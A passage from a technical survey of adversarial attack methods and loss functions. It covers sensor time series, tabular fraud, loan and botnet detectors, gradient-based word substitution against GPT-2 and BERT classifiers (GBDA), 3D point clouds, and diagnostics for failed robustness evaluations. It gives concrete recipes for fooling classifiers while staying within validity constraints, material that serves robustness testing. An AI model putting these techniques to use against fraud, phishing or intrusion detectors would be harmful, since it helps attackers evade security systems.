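Classifiers that run on a sliding window have the same problem. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a network at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that helps operators align a crystal that steers stray particles into an absorber. As the crystal turns, two monitors record radiation, and the network classifies each window of readings as showing good alignment ("channeling"), a partial effect or none. The attack models unfavorable sensor noise, since nobody is expected to tamper with the monitors.

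The loss is an ordinary classification term, but the perturbation has a structure that fits the instruments. A fluctuation in the beam affects both monitors at once, while electronic noise affects each separately:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\left(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,w_{t,c}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of monitor $c$ in the window, and the attacker chooses $u_t$ and $w_{t,c}$ between −1 and 1. The program also subtracts each window's mean and divides by its standard deviation before passing the window to the network. The same raw change therefore produces different normalised values in different windows, and an attack on the normalised values can produce inputs that no raw signal would give. Fink and colleagues attack the raw signal and pass the gradient back through the normalisation.

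On 296 test windows, clean accuracy was 93.9%. A standard attack on the normalised numbers seemed to leave only 9.5% robust accuracy, but discarding impossible inputs raised the figure to 76.7%. The paper's own attack left 79.4%. A third version, which attacked the normalised numbers and then renormalised them, left 66.9% after the same check. If the check is sound, the paper's own attack missed many errors, and the true robust accuracy is at most 66.9%. The paper's definition also counts a window as robust whenever the prediction doesn't change, even if it was already wrong.

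They then optimised one perturbation across windows 190 to 205 of a single recording, to lower the network's confidence in "channeling" in all of them at once. The prediction changed to "partial" in every window, and the class probabilities moved smoothly from one window to the next without any smoothness penalty. An operator relying on the network would have missed the right alignment and had to scan again. Each window differs from the one before by a single new reading, so the first and last of the sixteen share all but 15 of their readings, which makes the persistence of the error less surprising. One recording can't show how often such runs of errors are possible, but the test is more relevant to an operator than a count of individually misclassified windows.

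### Choosing when to attack

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, consider an attacker who sees the data as it arrives, keeps only a recent window of it, and alters about one time step in ten. The attack is FGSM or an iterative version of it, and the new part is how the attacker chooses when to use it. The forecaster predicts the next value of a household's power use and an interval that should contain it. The attacker attacks when the current interval is among the widest tenth of recent intervals.

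INTARG attacks when the interval is wide, which is when the model is least certain, often at demand peaks. The paper treats a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it usually indicates uncertainty. The paper also explains elsewhere that these intervals widen when demand is volatile.

INTARG's main result is an error up to 2.17 times as large as a non-selective attack's on one dataset and 2.42 times on another. But INTARG's error counts only the steps it altered, which are hard to predict even without an attack. Suppose the clean error is 0.20 on the steps INTARG selects and 0.05 on average, and either attack adds 0.05 to each step it alters. The selective attack then has an error of 0.25 and the non-selective one 0.10, a ratio of 2.5. The results tables list no clean error for the selected steps, so readers can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the selection.

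Selecting which time steps to attack made the attack harder to detect. With FGSM and a budget of 0.05 on the first dataset, a detector's F1 score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. But the attacker still has to choose the direction of the perturbation. The squared error of the next value depends on that value, which hasn't arrived yet in a live attack, so the directional loss is the safer choice there.

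## Tables, text and 3D points

A lender's table might list each applicant's income in dollars and age in years. If an attacker raises the income by 500 and the age by 5, the $L_2$ distance is 500.02. Nearly all of that comes from the income, although the five extra years are much easier to notice. Dividing each column by its standard deviation puts the two columns on the same scale. With standard deviations of $20,000 and 12 years, the changes become 0.025 for income and 0.42 for age.

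Rescaling doesn't help with columns that the attacker can't change, such as the lender's own records, or with columns whose values are determined by other columns. The attacker can easily handle the unchangeable columns by setting their gradient to zero. The dependent columns require a new term in the loss or a new step in the attack.

### Weighting the columns an expert would check

A loan officer looks harder at income than at an applicant's number of pets. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore multiply each column's change by an importance $v_j$ before measuring the distance:

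$$\min_\delta\; \text{CE}(x+\delta,\ t) + \lambda\,\|v \odot \delta\|_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means column-by-column multiplication, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the distance. Suppose an applicant is 1 point short of approval, and the score rises by 2 per unit of income and by 1 per unit of pets. The change that gains approval with the smallest $L_2$ distance adds 0.4 to income and 0.2 to pets. If income has an importance of 1 and pets 0.25, the change with the smallest weighted distance adds 0.1 to income and 0.8 to pets. Compared with the first change, the second raises the $L_2$ distance from 0.45 to 0.81 but lowers the weighted distance from 0.40 to 0.22.

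The attack, LowProFool, uses gradient descent, clips each column to the range in the data and keeps the successful row with the smallest weighted distance. For importance, it takes the size of each column's correlation with the label. Ballet and colleagues compared it with DeepFool on four financial datasets:

| Dataset | LowProFool: success | $L_2$ | Weighted | DeepFool: success | $L_2$ | Weighted |
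|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94.0% | 0.344 | 0.039 | 100% | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 85.6% | 0.061 | 0.002 | 99.6% | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Australian credit | 96.8% | 0.710 | 0.210 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club loans | 94.4% | 0.124 | 0.014 | 99.6% | 0.107 | 0.024 |

LowProFool achieves a smaller weighted distance than DeepFool, which doesn't try to minimise it. No loan officers took part in the comparison, so it doesn't show whether they would notice LowProFool's changes less. Weighting by correlation can also miss columns that experts care about. If the youngest and the oldest applicants both default often, age may have a correlation near zero with default, and the attacker can then change it with almost no increase in the weighted distance. On the Australian data, the average weighted change was nearly four times the distance from an applicant to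 the nearest other applicant, so it is hard to call the changes imperceptible.

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), a paper on fraud detection, adds a second weight based on whether human operators check a column. That information is more useful than a correlation if the tester can get it.

Weighting columns individually can't preserve the relations between them. For example, 19 is a normal age and 20 years is a normal length of employment, but no real row contains both. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) argues that $L_p$ limits ignore correlations between features and the boundaries between categories, and shows that FGSM visibly moves rows of census data away from the original distribution.

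### Turning rules into penalties

Some relations are exact. The monthly instalment $I$ on a loan follows from the amount $A$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the term $T$ in months:

$$I = \frac{A\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi et al., 2021) turns each such rule into a penalty that is zero when a row obeys the rule and grows as the row gets further from obeying it.

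| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b+\tau)$, with a tiny $\tau$ |
| $a$ is one of several allowed values | distance to the nearest allowed value |
| both of two rules | sum of their penalties |
| either of two rules | the smaller penalty |

For a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months, the formula gives an instalment of $332.14. If the attack lowers the amount to $9,000 and leaves the other columns alone, the instalment should be $298.93, so the penalty is 332.14 − 298.93 = 33.21. The penalty's gradient is 1 with respect to the instalment and −0.033 with respect to the amount. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore lowers the instalment, which brings the row back in line with the formula, but it also raises the amount, which may work against the classification term.

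If the lender offers only terms of 36 or 60 months, a term of 45 adds a penalty of 9. An if-then rule becomes an either-or rule. In a phishing dataset, a web address that contains "http" must also contain a slash, so either the count of "http" is zero or the count of slashes is above zero. Because $\tau$ is tiny, a slash count of 0.001 satisfies the penalty but then rounds to zero, which breaks the rule again. Writing the rule for counts as "at least 1" avoids this.

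The gradient attack, CPGD, adds all the penalties to the usual loss:

$$\min_\delta\; -\text{CE}(x+\delta,\ y) + \sum_{\omega}\text{penalty}(x+\delta,\ \omega) \quad\text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The penalties have no weights, so their influence on the loss depends on the units, as it did for DTW-AR. The 33.21 would dominate the cross-entropy if measured in dollars but have little effect if measured in thousands of dollars.

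The paper's second attack, MOEVA, needs no weights because it doesn't add the terms together. It is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered rows, recombines them and changes them at random. It favours rows that no other row beats on the model's score, the distance and the total penalty at once. It needs no gradient, so it also works on random forests. The table gives success rates against neural networks for Lending Club loans and for botnet detection. In the table's second row, the solver runs after PGD has finished and looks for a nearby data row that obeys the rules.

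| Data | Attack | Fools the model, rules ignored | Obeys the rules | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | PGD, then a solver | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| | CPGD | 22.0% | 61.7% | 9.9% |
| | MOEVA | 99.9% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Botnets | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | PGD, then a solver | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| | CPGD | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | MOEVA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PGD always beats the botnet detector if the rules are ignored, but it never produced traffic that could exist. Testing with CPGD alone would lead to the mistaken conclusion that the detector is safe. Simonetto and colleagues attribute CPGD's failure to the 360 rules in the botnet data, whose gradients can point in different directions. The missing weights may have contributed, since the loss sets 360 penalties against a single classification term.

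### Repairing the row instead

A program can also fix the example row directly. After the attack lowers the amount, the program recomputes the instalment as $298.93, so the rule holds exactly without a penalty term to balance. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) do this after every gradient step of an attack called CAPGD, which also keeps the penalties. CAPGD adds momentum and a second, random starting point, and halves the step size when progress stalls.

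Repair covers only rules of the form "this column equals that formula". An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), explains that repairing other relations could start a cycle in which each repair breaks another rule. The method also rounds whole-number columns back towards the original value, so a count that rose from 3 to 4.7 becomes 4. Repair comes after the projection and can push a row over the budget, so the program has to check the distance again at the end.

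CAPGD is fast, and MOEVA finds rows that CAPGD misses. The combined attack CAA runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. Here is the robust accuracy of six of the twenty networks, where a row that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack. TabNet, VIME, TabTransformer and STG are network designs for tables.

| Data and network | Clean | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD, no repair after steps | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
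|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 30.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnets, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

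Repair after each step made a large difference on the loan dataset and none on the others. The paper's headline gain of 81 points over CPGD is on the phishing dataset, so repair did not contribute to it. The adaptive step size helped on more datasets. Without it, the intensive-care network kept 42.3% accuracy under attack instead of 10.2%.

LowProFool found valid adversarial rows for only three inputs across all the datasets and networks. Its weights may make a change less conspicuous, but they don't ensure that the changed row is possible. A gradient attack can also greatly overestimate robustness. On the botnet data, one network's accuracy fell from 96.1% under the gradient attack to zero once the search was used. CAA doesn't always find the worst case either. On the loan data, STG's accuracy under CAA rose from 38.5% at a budget of 1 to 48.9% at a budget of 5, although a larger budget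 should never raise accuracy.

Repair also casts doubt on a defence from the 2021 paper. Simonetto and colleagues added columns that each record whether exactly one of two other columns is at or above its average, and these new columns must stay consistent with the originals. This cut MOEVA's success from 97.5% to 80.4% on loans and from 100% to zero on botnets. But an attacker who knows the rule can recompute the new columns after each change, so the protection may come from a weakness in the attack.

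More recent work keeps this general approach. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD and CAA, with the same penalties and repair, to test models pretrained for many tables. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) states the problem in minimum-distance form, as finding the smallest $L_2$ change that fools a two-class model while satisfying every rule.

### What a change costs the attacker

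Importance weights describe what an inspector might notice. A fraudster may care more about the price of each change, which gives a different distance:

$$\text{cost}(\delta) = \sum_j c_j\,|\delta_j|$$

Here $c_j$ is the price of changing column $j$ by one unit. Suppose a fraudster can get past a model by adding either 2 standard deviations of savings, at $40 each in borrowing fees, or half a standard deviation of account age, at $400 per standard deviation. The change in account age is smaller under $L_2$ (0.5 against 2), but it costs $200, while the change in savings costs $80. If the fraud is worth $60, neither attack is worth making. Simonetto and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso with proposing to count both the cost and the benefit of a change. Simonetto and colleagues use plain $L_2$ in their own experiments because nobody had compared the alternatives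 with each other or tested them on people.

Simonetto and colleagues describe a 2020 attack on network intrusion detectors that uses a similar idea. The attack sorts features into groups by how hard they are to change and gives each group its own weight in the Carlini–Wagner loss.

*CaFA* (2025) extracts its rules from the data, since most tables come without a list of them. It treats these rules as soft, because a single malformed row could otherwise rule out a pattern that holds for 99% of the data. The attack first looks for a change that fools the model and takes the attacker little effort, then uses a solver to adjust the row so that it fits the rules again. PGD followed by a solver failed completely in the 2021 tests, so anyone using this order should confirm that the final row still fools the model.

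### Text: a distribution over words

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. Limiting the number of edits doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence. Older attacks replaced words by trial and error, using synonyms or words predicted by a language model.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) makes the loss differentiable by optimising probabilities instead of words. A text classifier first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each one to a list of numbers, its embedding. The attack, GBDA, keeps a table $\Theta$ with a score for each vocabulary token at each position in the text. Softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities, and the classifier receives the average of the embeddings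 weighted by those probabilities. If "good" has the embedding (1, 0) and "fine" has (0, 1), probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give (0.9, 0.1), and this average changes smoothly with the scores.

The finished attack has to consist of real tokens, so the optimisation should favour mixtures that are nearly pure. GBDA adds random noise $g$ to the scores and divides by a temperature $T$, a method called Gumbel-softmax:

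$$\tilde\pi_{i,j} = \frac{e^{(\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/T}}{\sum_v e^{(\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T}}$$

If two words have scores of 2 and 0 and noise of 0.1 and 1.2, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. A temperature of 0.1 gives 0.9999 and 0.0001, which puts almost all the probability on one word.

At the start, every score is zero except the original token's, which is 12 or 15. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of 76%, so a 100-token text would start with about 24 replacements. A score of 15 raises the probability to 98.5%, so the same text would start with one or two.

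### Fluency and meaning

The attacker then minimises three terms, averaged over the random noise:

$$\min_\Theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i + \kappa,\ 0\right) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\left(1 - R(x,\tilde\pi)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the margin loss. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so it penalises clumsy wording. $R$ is BERTScore, which measures how similar the new text is in meaning to the original. It matches each original token to the closest token in the new text, using embeddings that take the surrounding words into account, then averages the similarities with more weight on rare words.

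Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and use separate data to choose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200 and $\kappa$ from 3, 5 and 10. In an invented example of what the weights do, the model correctly classifies "The plot was dull" as a negative review with a margin of 6, and $\kappa$ is 5.

| Last word | Margin term | NLL | $1-R$ | Loss, $\lambda_{\text{sim}}=20$ | Loss, $\lambda_{\text{sim}}=100$ |
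|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull (original) | 11 | 14 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| xqj | 0 | 26 | 0.10 | 28 | 36 |
| superb | 0 | 14 | 0.08 | 15.6 | 22 |
| unhurried | 0 | 16 | 0.04 | 16.8 | 20 |

The fluency term rules out the nonsense word. At the lower weight, the attack picks "superb", which reverses the meaning, so the model's new answer is correct. At the higher weight, it picks "unhurried". At weights above 225, the original sentence has the lowest loss, so the attack leaves it unchanged.

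The best weight also depends on the length of the text. The similarity score is an average over words, while the NLL, as printed, is a sum. One bad replacement therefore lowers similarity one-twentieth as much in a 200-word review as in a ten-word sentence, but raises the NLL by about the same amount in both.

After 100 optimisation steps, GBDA draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one the model misclassifies. The next table gives accuracy before and after the attack for 1,000 inputs per task. A separate sentence encoder measures similarity, where 1 means identical.

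| Task | GPT-2: before | After | Similarity | BERT: before | After | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (article topics) | 99.2% | 5.2% | 0.91 | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.80 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.8% | 6.6% | 0.90 | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 97.8% | 2.9% | 0.94 | 97.3% | 4.7% | 0.92 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8% | 7.6% | 0.98 | 93.0% | 3.0% | 0.92 |

The similarity scores can miss changes in meaning. In one example, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. The attack changes "There is no assigned value" for pesticides in water to "There is varying assigned value", and the model's answer changes from contradiction to entailment. The new sentence makes nearly the opposite claim, so the new answer may be correct. In another example, changing "personal computers" to "personal consumers" in a news report changes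 the model's label from science to business. Guo and colleagues did not ask people to label the attacked texts, so some of these successes are probably correct answers to texts whose meaning changed.

Texts sampled from GBDA's attack on GPT-2 also fooled BERT, even though the attacker saw only BERT's final labels. On AG News, they reduced its accuracy to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries, compared with 10.6% after 213 queries for BERT-Attack, a word-replacement method. BAE reduced accuracy only to 13.0%, but its texts were more similar to the originals (0.75, against 0.69 for GBDA). BAE had the highest similarity on every task, so BERT's lower accuracy under GBDA comes partly from larger changes to the text.

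GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. The classifier may also split the resulting text into different tokens from those GBDA produced ("jui" + "cy" can become "juic" + "y"), but this affected only about 2% of tokens, and the accuracies above already account for it.

The networks date from 2018 and 2019, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current models, but the loss has remained relevant to later work. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as one of the gradient attacks relevant to its search for hidden triggers, and *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023) uses similar terms for fluency and meaning to attack the prompts of an image generator.

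### 3D points: Chamfer and Hausdorff distances

A laser scanner or depth camera records an object as a point cloud, a list of positions in space. The order of the list has no meaning, and the attacker may add points, so comparing the original and altered clouds point by point in list order can be misleading or impossible.

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, compare each point $y$ in the attacked cloud $S'$ with the nearest point in the original cloud $S$. The Chamfer distance averages the squared gaps, and the Hausdorff distance takes the largest:

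$$D_C = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|_2^2, \qquad D_H = \max_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|_2^2$$

Take four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Change | Squared $L_2$, in list order | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift every point by 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lift one point by 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Move the last point onto its neighbour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

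Reversing the list correctly leaves both distances at zero. The Chamfer distance is the same for a slight lift of the whole line as for one stray point, and the problem grows with the number of points. In a cloud of 1,024 points, moving one point out by 0.32 gives the same Chamfer distance as moving all of them by 0.01. The Hausdorff distance is 1,024 times larger for the stray point than for the shift of the whole cloud.

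The one-sided formulas give a distance of 0 in the last row, even though the end of the line has disappeared, because every remaining point still sits on an original one. Xiang and colleagues use these formulas only for attacks that add points and leave the originals in place, where this problem doesn't arise. An attacker who moves points should also measure from the original cloud to the attacked one, which gives a Hausdorff distance of 1 in the last row.

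Their loss is Carlini and Wagner's weighted sum, with a targeted margin and a ten-step search for the weight, which here multiplies the distance. They attacked PointNet, a network that reads point clouds directly, using everyday objects, each made of 1,024 points and scaled to fit a ball of radius 1. To add points, the attack copies some of the points that most influence PointNet's decision and shifts the copies. It reached its target in all 2,250 cases with either Hausdorff or Chamfer distance. It added 88 points on average with Hausdorff, the furthest about 0.1 from the object, and 51 with Chamfer, which left more obvious outliers. When they moved existing points instead, each moved point still corresponded to its original, so they could use plain $L_2$, and again every attack succeeded.

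The moved points fooled a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, only 5.5% of the time, and other network designs even less often. Xiang and colleagues suggest that something about 3D networks may hinder transfer. But their loss also stops pushing the points once they cross the decision boundary, which hurts transfer on images, so the test can't show how much each factor contributes.

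Later work confirms the problem with the Chamfer distance. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) adds a Hausdorff penalty because a few outliers barely raise the Chamfer distance, and *Adaptive Local Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds for Augmented Reality* (2023) uses the sum of the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023), an attack with a Chamfer weight of 0.1 and a limit of 30 cm moved only a few points, but by large distances, because the limit applied to the average rather than to each point.

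A hard limit on how far each point can move also prevents stray points. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) combines a Chamfer penalty, with a weight of up to 10, with an $L_\infty$ limit. If no coordinate can move by more than 0.05, no point can move by more than 0.087, so the stray point at 0.32 is impossible. The limit applies to all points at once, whereas a Hausdorff penalty pushes back only the furthest point at any moment. Because the limit requires each point to have a counterpart in the original cloud, it suits attacks that move points but not those that add them.

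Some newer attacks are designed more to keep the object believable than to stay close to the original points. *PWAVEP* (2026), a paper on defences, describes attacks that hide the change where the surface is already complex or sharply curved. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) loosens the closeness requirement and allows small, plausible deformations of the whole shape, to make the attack transfer better and survive defences. A smooth bend moves many points, so it can have a larger Chamfer distance than a few obvious stray points.

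Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are still the usual way to report results, as in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025). *Topo-ADV* (2026) describes an attack that alters features such as an object's holes. It reports a 100% success rate on noisy real-world scans, with Chamfer distances of 0.0037 on PointNet and 0.0396 on another network. On the same collection of objects that Xiang and colleagues used, the attack's Chamfer distance is 0.0024, compared with 0.32 for an earlier attack. Its Hausdorff distance there is still 0.23, so at least one point is that far from its nearest counterpart, which would be easy to see on an object of radius 1.

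Such figures are hard to compare between papers because the definitions differ. Xiang and colleagues square each gap and measure from the attacked cloud, while the 2023 augmentation paper does not square the gaps and measures from the original cloud. Moving every point by 0.01 gives 0.0001 under the first definition and 0.01 under the second.

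## Checking whether the loss worked

When an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the attack missed it, and robust accuracy is the same in both cases. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with tailored attacks. Tramèr's team used only known techniques to reduce the accuracy of all thirteen below the claimed figures, and in most cases they started with a better loss.

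A tester can look for these symptoms, in this order:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero | Rounding, or a part of the model with no useful derivative | Count the zeros on a few inputs, then divide the logits by 10 or 100 and rerun |
| The loss improves but no label changes | The loss rewards something other than a wrong answer | Plot the margin next to the loss |
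| Accuracy stays above zero at a very large budget | The attack gets stuck | Attack a few inputs with no limit on distance |
| More steps or restarts lower accuracy | The attack stopped too early | Double both until accuracy stops falling, then try a different kind of attack |
| The last step is worse than an earlier one | Steps that are too long, or a noisy loss | Check the label at every step and keep the best result |

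### Gradients that are zero or useless

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) check ten inputs before running the full attack. Their program raises an alarm if every entry of a gradient is zero or if the gradient can't be computed. This check misses gradients with only some zero entries, so counting the zeros is also worthwhile.

Dividing the logits by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so if that alone lowers accuracy under attack, there is a problem with the loss. One of the thirteen defences assigned each image to the nearest of ten fixed points, one per class. Its largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits cut its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%, which indicated a problem with the loss but didn't fix it. When Tramèr and colleagues minimised the distance to each wrong class's point directly,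 accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Some models include a step with no useful derivative, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. The attacker can often keep this step when computing the model's output and ignore it when computing the gradient.

A nonzero gradient can also be useless. The k-winners-take-all defence (k-WTA) keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so tiny changes to the input make the loss jump. Pintor and colleagues test for this by comparing the loss at an input with the loss at 100 random points within 0.001 of it. An average change of 10% or more raises an alarm. For example, if the loss is 2.0 at the input and 1.5 and 2.4 at two nearby points, the average change is 22.5%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 nearby points. This cut k-WTA's accuracy under attack from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version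 with adversarial training.

### A better loss value but the same label

Another defence trained one detector per class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its inventors attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. But if the scores go from (5, 3, 1) to (8, 6, 4), with the true class first, the highest wrong score doubles while the true class still leads by 2. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the highest one, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

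A loss is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, but an inconsistent loss can still work. One attack on a defence where three networks vote used the average of their probabilities as its loss. That average is a poor measure of success, because a wrong class with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 would win the vote with an average of only 0.4. The attack still reduced the defence's accuracy to 1.5%.

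### Accuracy at a very large budget

One ensemble of networks kept nearly 40% accuracy under attack at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5. Accuracy that high means the attack is broken, because an attacker with this budget can turn every image the same mid-grey, which limits any model to 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Accuracy did fall as the budget grew, and the ensemble's inventors had taken that as evidence that their gradients were sound.

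The cause was a chain of sigmoid, logarithm and softmax operations that magnified rounding errors. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and switched to the margin loss. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. When they targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points and kept any successful example found along the way, accuracy fell below 5%.

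### More steps, more restarts

A second ensemble had a reported accuracy of 48% at a budget of 0.01, after attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Published attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
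| Brendel–Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who looked only at the number of steps would have settled on 10%. Unlike PGD, the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. A flat curve therefore shows that one attack has converged, but another may still do better.

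Pintor and colleagues measure convergence from the lowest loss found so far. They flag an attack as unconverged if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. If the lowest loss falls from 3.0 to 1.1 by step 90 and to 1.0 by step 100, the last ten steps account for 5%, and the attack needs to run longer.

### Throwing away a success

An attack can cross the decision boundary at step 40 and be back on the correct side at step 100. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last step even when only an earlier one had succeeded. With k-WTA, this missed a successful perturbation on 23% of inputs. If that is a share of all 100 test images, keeping those successes would have cut accuracy from 67% to about 44% without any change to the loss. AttackBench avoids the problem by recording the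 best perturbation each attack finds.

### Correcting seven evaluations

Pintor and colleagues use six alarms. Four detect missing gradients, noisy losses, unfinished attacks and discarded successes. The fifth detects attacks that fool a surrogate but not the real defence, and the sixth detects attacks that fail even with no distance limit. The researchers repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, then corrected the problems the alarms had revealed. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images, so each percentage point is one image. The last two columns show APGD's results without corrections.

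| Defence | Main problem | Original attack | Corrected attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| k-WTA | Noisy loss | 67% | 9% | 35% | 28% |
| Random image transformations | Noisy loss | 32% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Diverse ensemble | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise-and-distance detector | Too little progress per step | 77% | 1% | 3% | 68% |
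| JPEG compression | Fools the surrogate only | 74% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| Extra "reject" class | Too little progress per step | 75% | 3% | 2% | 20% |

(The paper's text gives 0.01% for JPEG compression, which is impossible with 100 images. The diverse ensemble is the one in the previous table, here with a budget about three times larger.)

The checks found no problems in two evaluations that were already sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. But Pintor and colleagues warn that passing the checks doesn't prove a model is robust, since a stronger attack may exist.

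An alarm doesn't prove that the loss failed, either. They tested six newer defences, all of which raised the alarm for attacks without a distance limit. They call those evaluations unreliable but did not find lower accuracies for these models. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still find most of the errors within a small budget.

### When the margin loss wins for the wrong reason

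The noise-and-distance detector in the table, published by Hu and colleagues in 2019, rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack on the image needs too many steps to change its label. In their tests, PGD succeeded 32% of the time with the margin loss and 8.5% with cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues thought the gap was suspiciously large, because the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most.

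They found the reason in the code, where the inventors' version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. For a confident network, the gradient of cross-entropy often has a length of 0.00001 or less, so with a step size of 0.01, fifty steps move no pixel by more than 0.000005. PGD could still make progress with the margin loss, whose gradient is steadier. APGD, which normalises the gradient, left only 3% accuracy with cross-entropy in the simplified version that Pintor and colleagues tested. The original comparison is therefore weak evidence about which loss is better.

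The inventors had also built a custom loss with four terms. The first, the classification term, made the classifier wrong, one kept its prediction stable under noise, and two kept the image close enough to a decision boundary to pass the step test. Only the classification term had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this term dominated the sum and the other three hardly affected the result, but they did not measure it.

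Their own attack, which avoided the sum, used ordinary PGD to make a confidently misclassified image, then searched along the line between that image and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's tests. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

### AutoAttack and what it misses

APGD with DLR defeated distillation but not the noise-and-distance detector, while APGD with cross-entropy defeated the detector but not distillation. AutoAttack guards against such failures by running four attacks with different objectives and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

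| Attack | What it minimises | Effort per input |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | Negative cross-entropy of the true class | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted | Targeted DLR | Nine targets, 100 steps each |
| FAB, targeted | Distance to the decision boundary | Nine targets, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Margin, by random changes without gradients | 5,000 queries |

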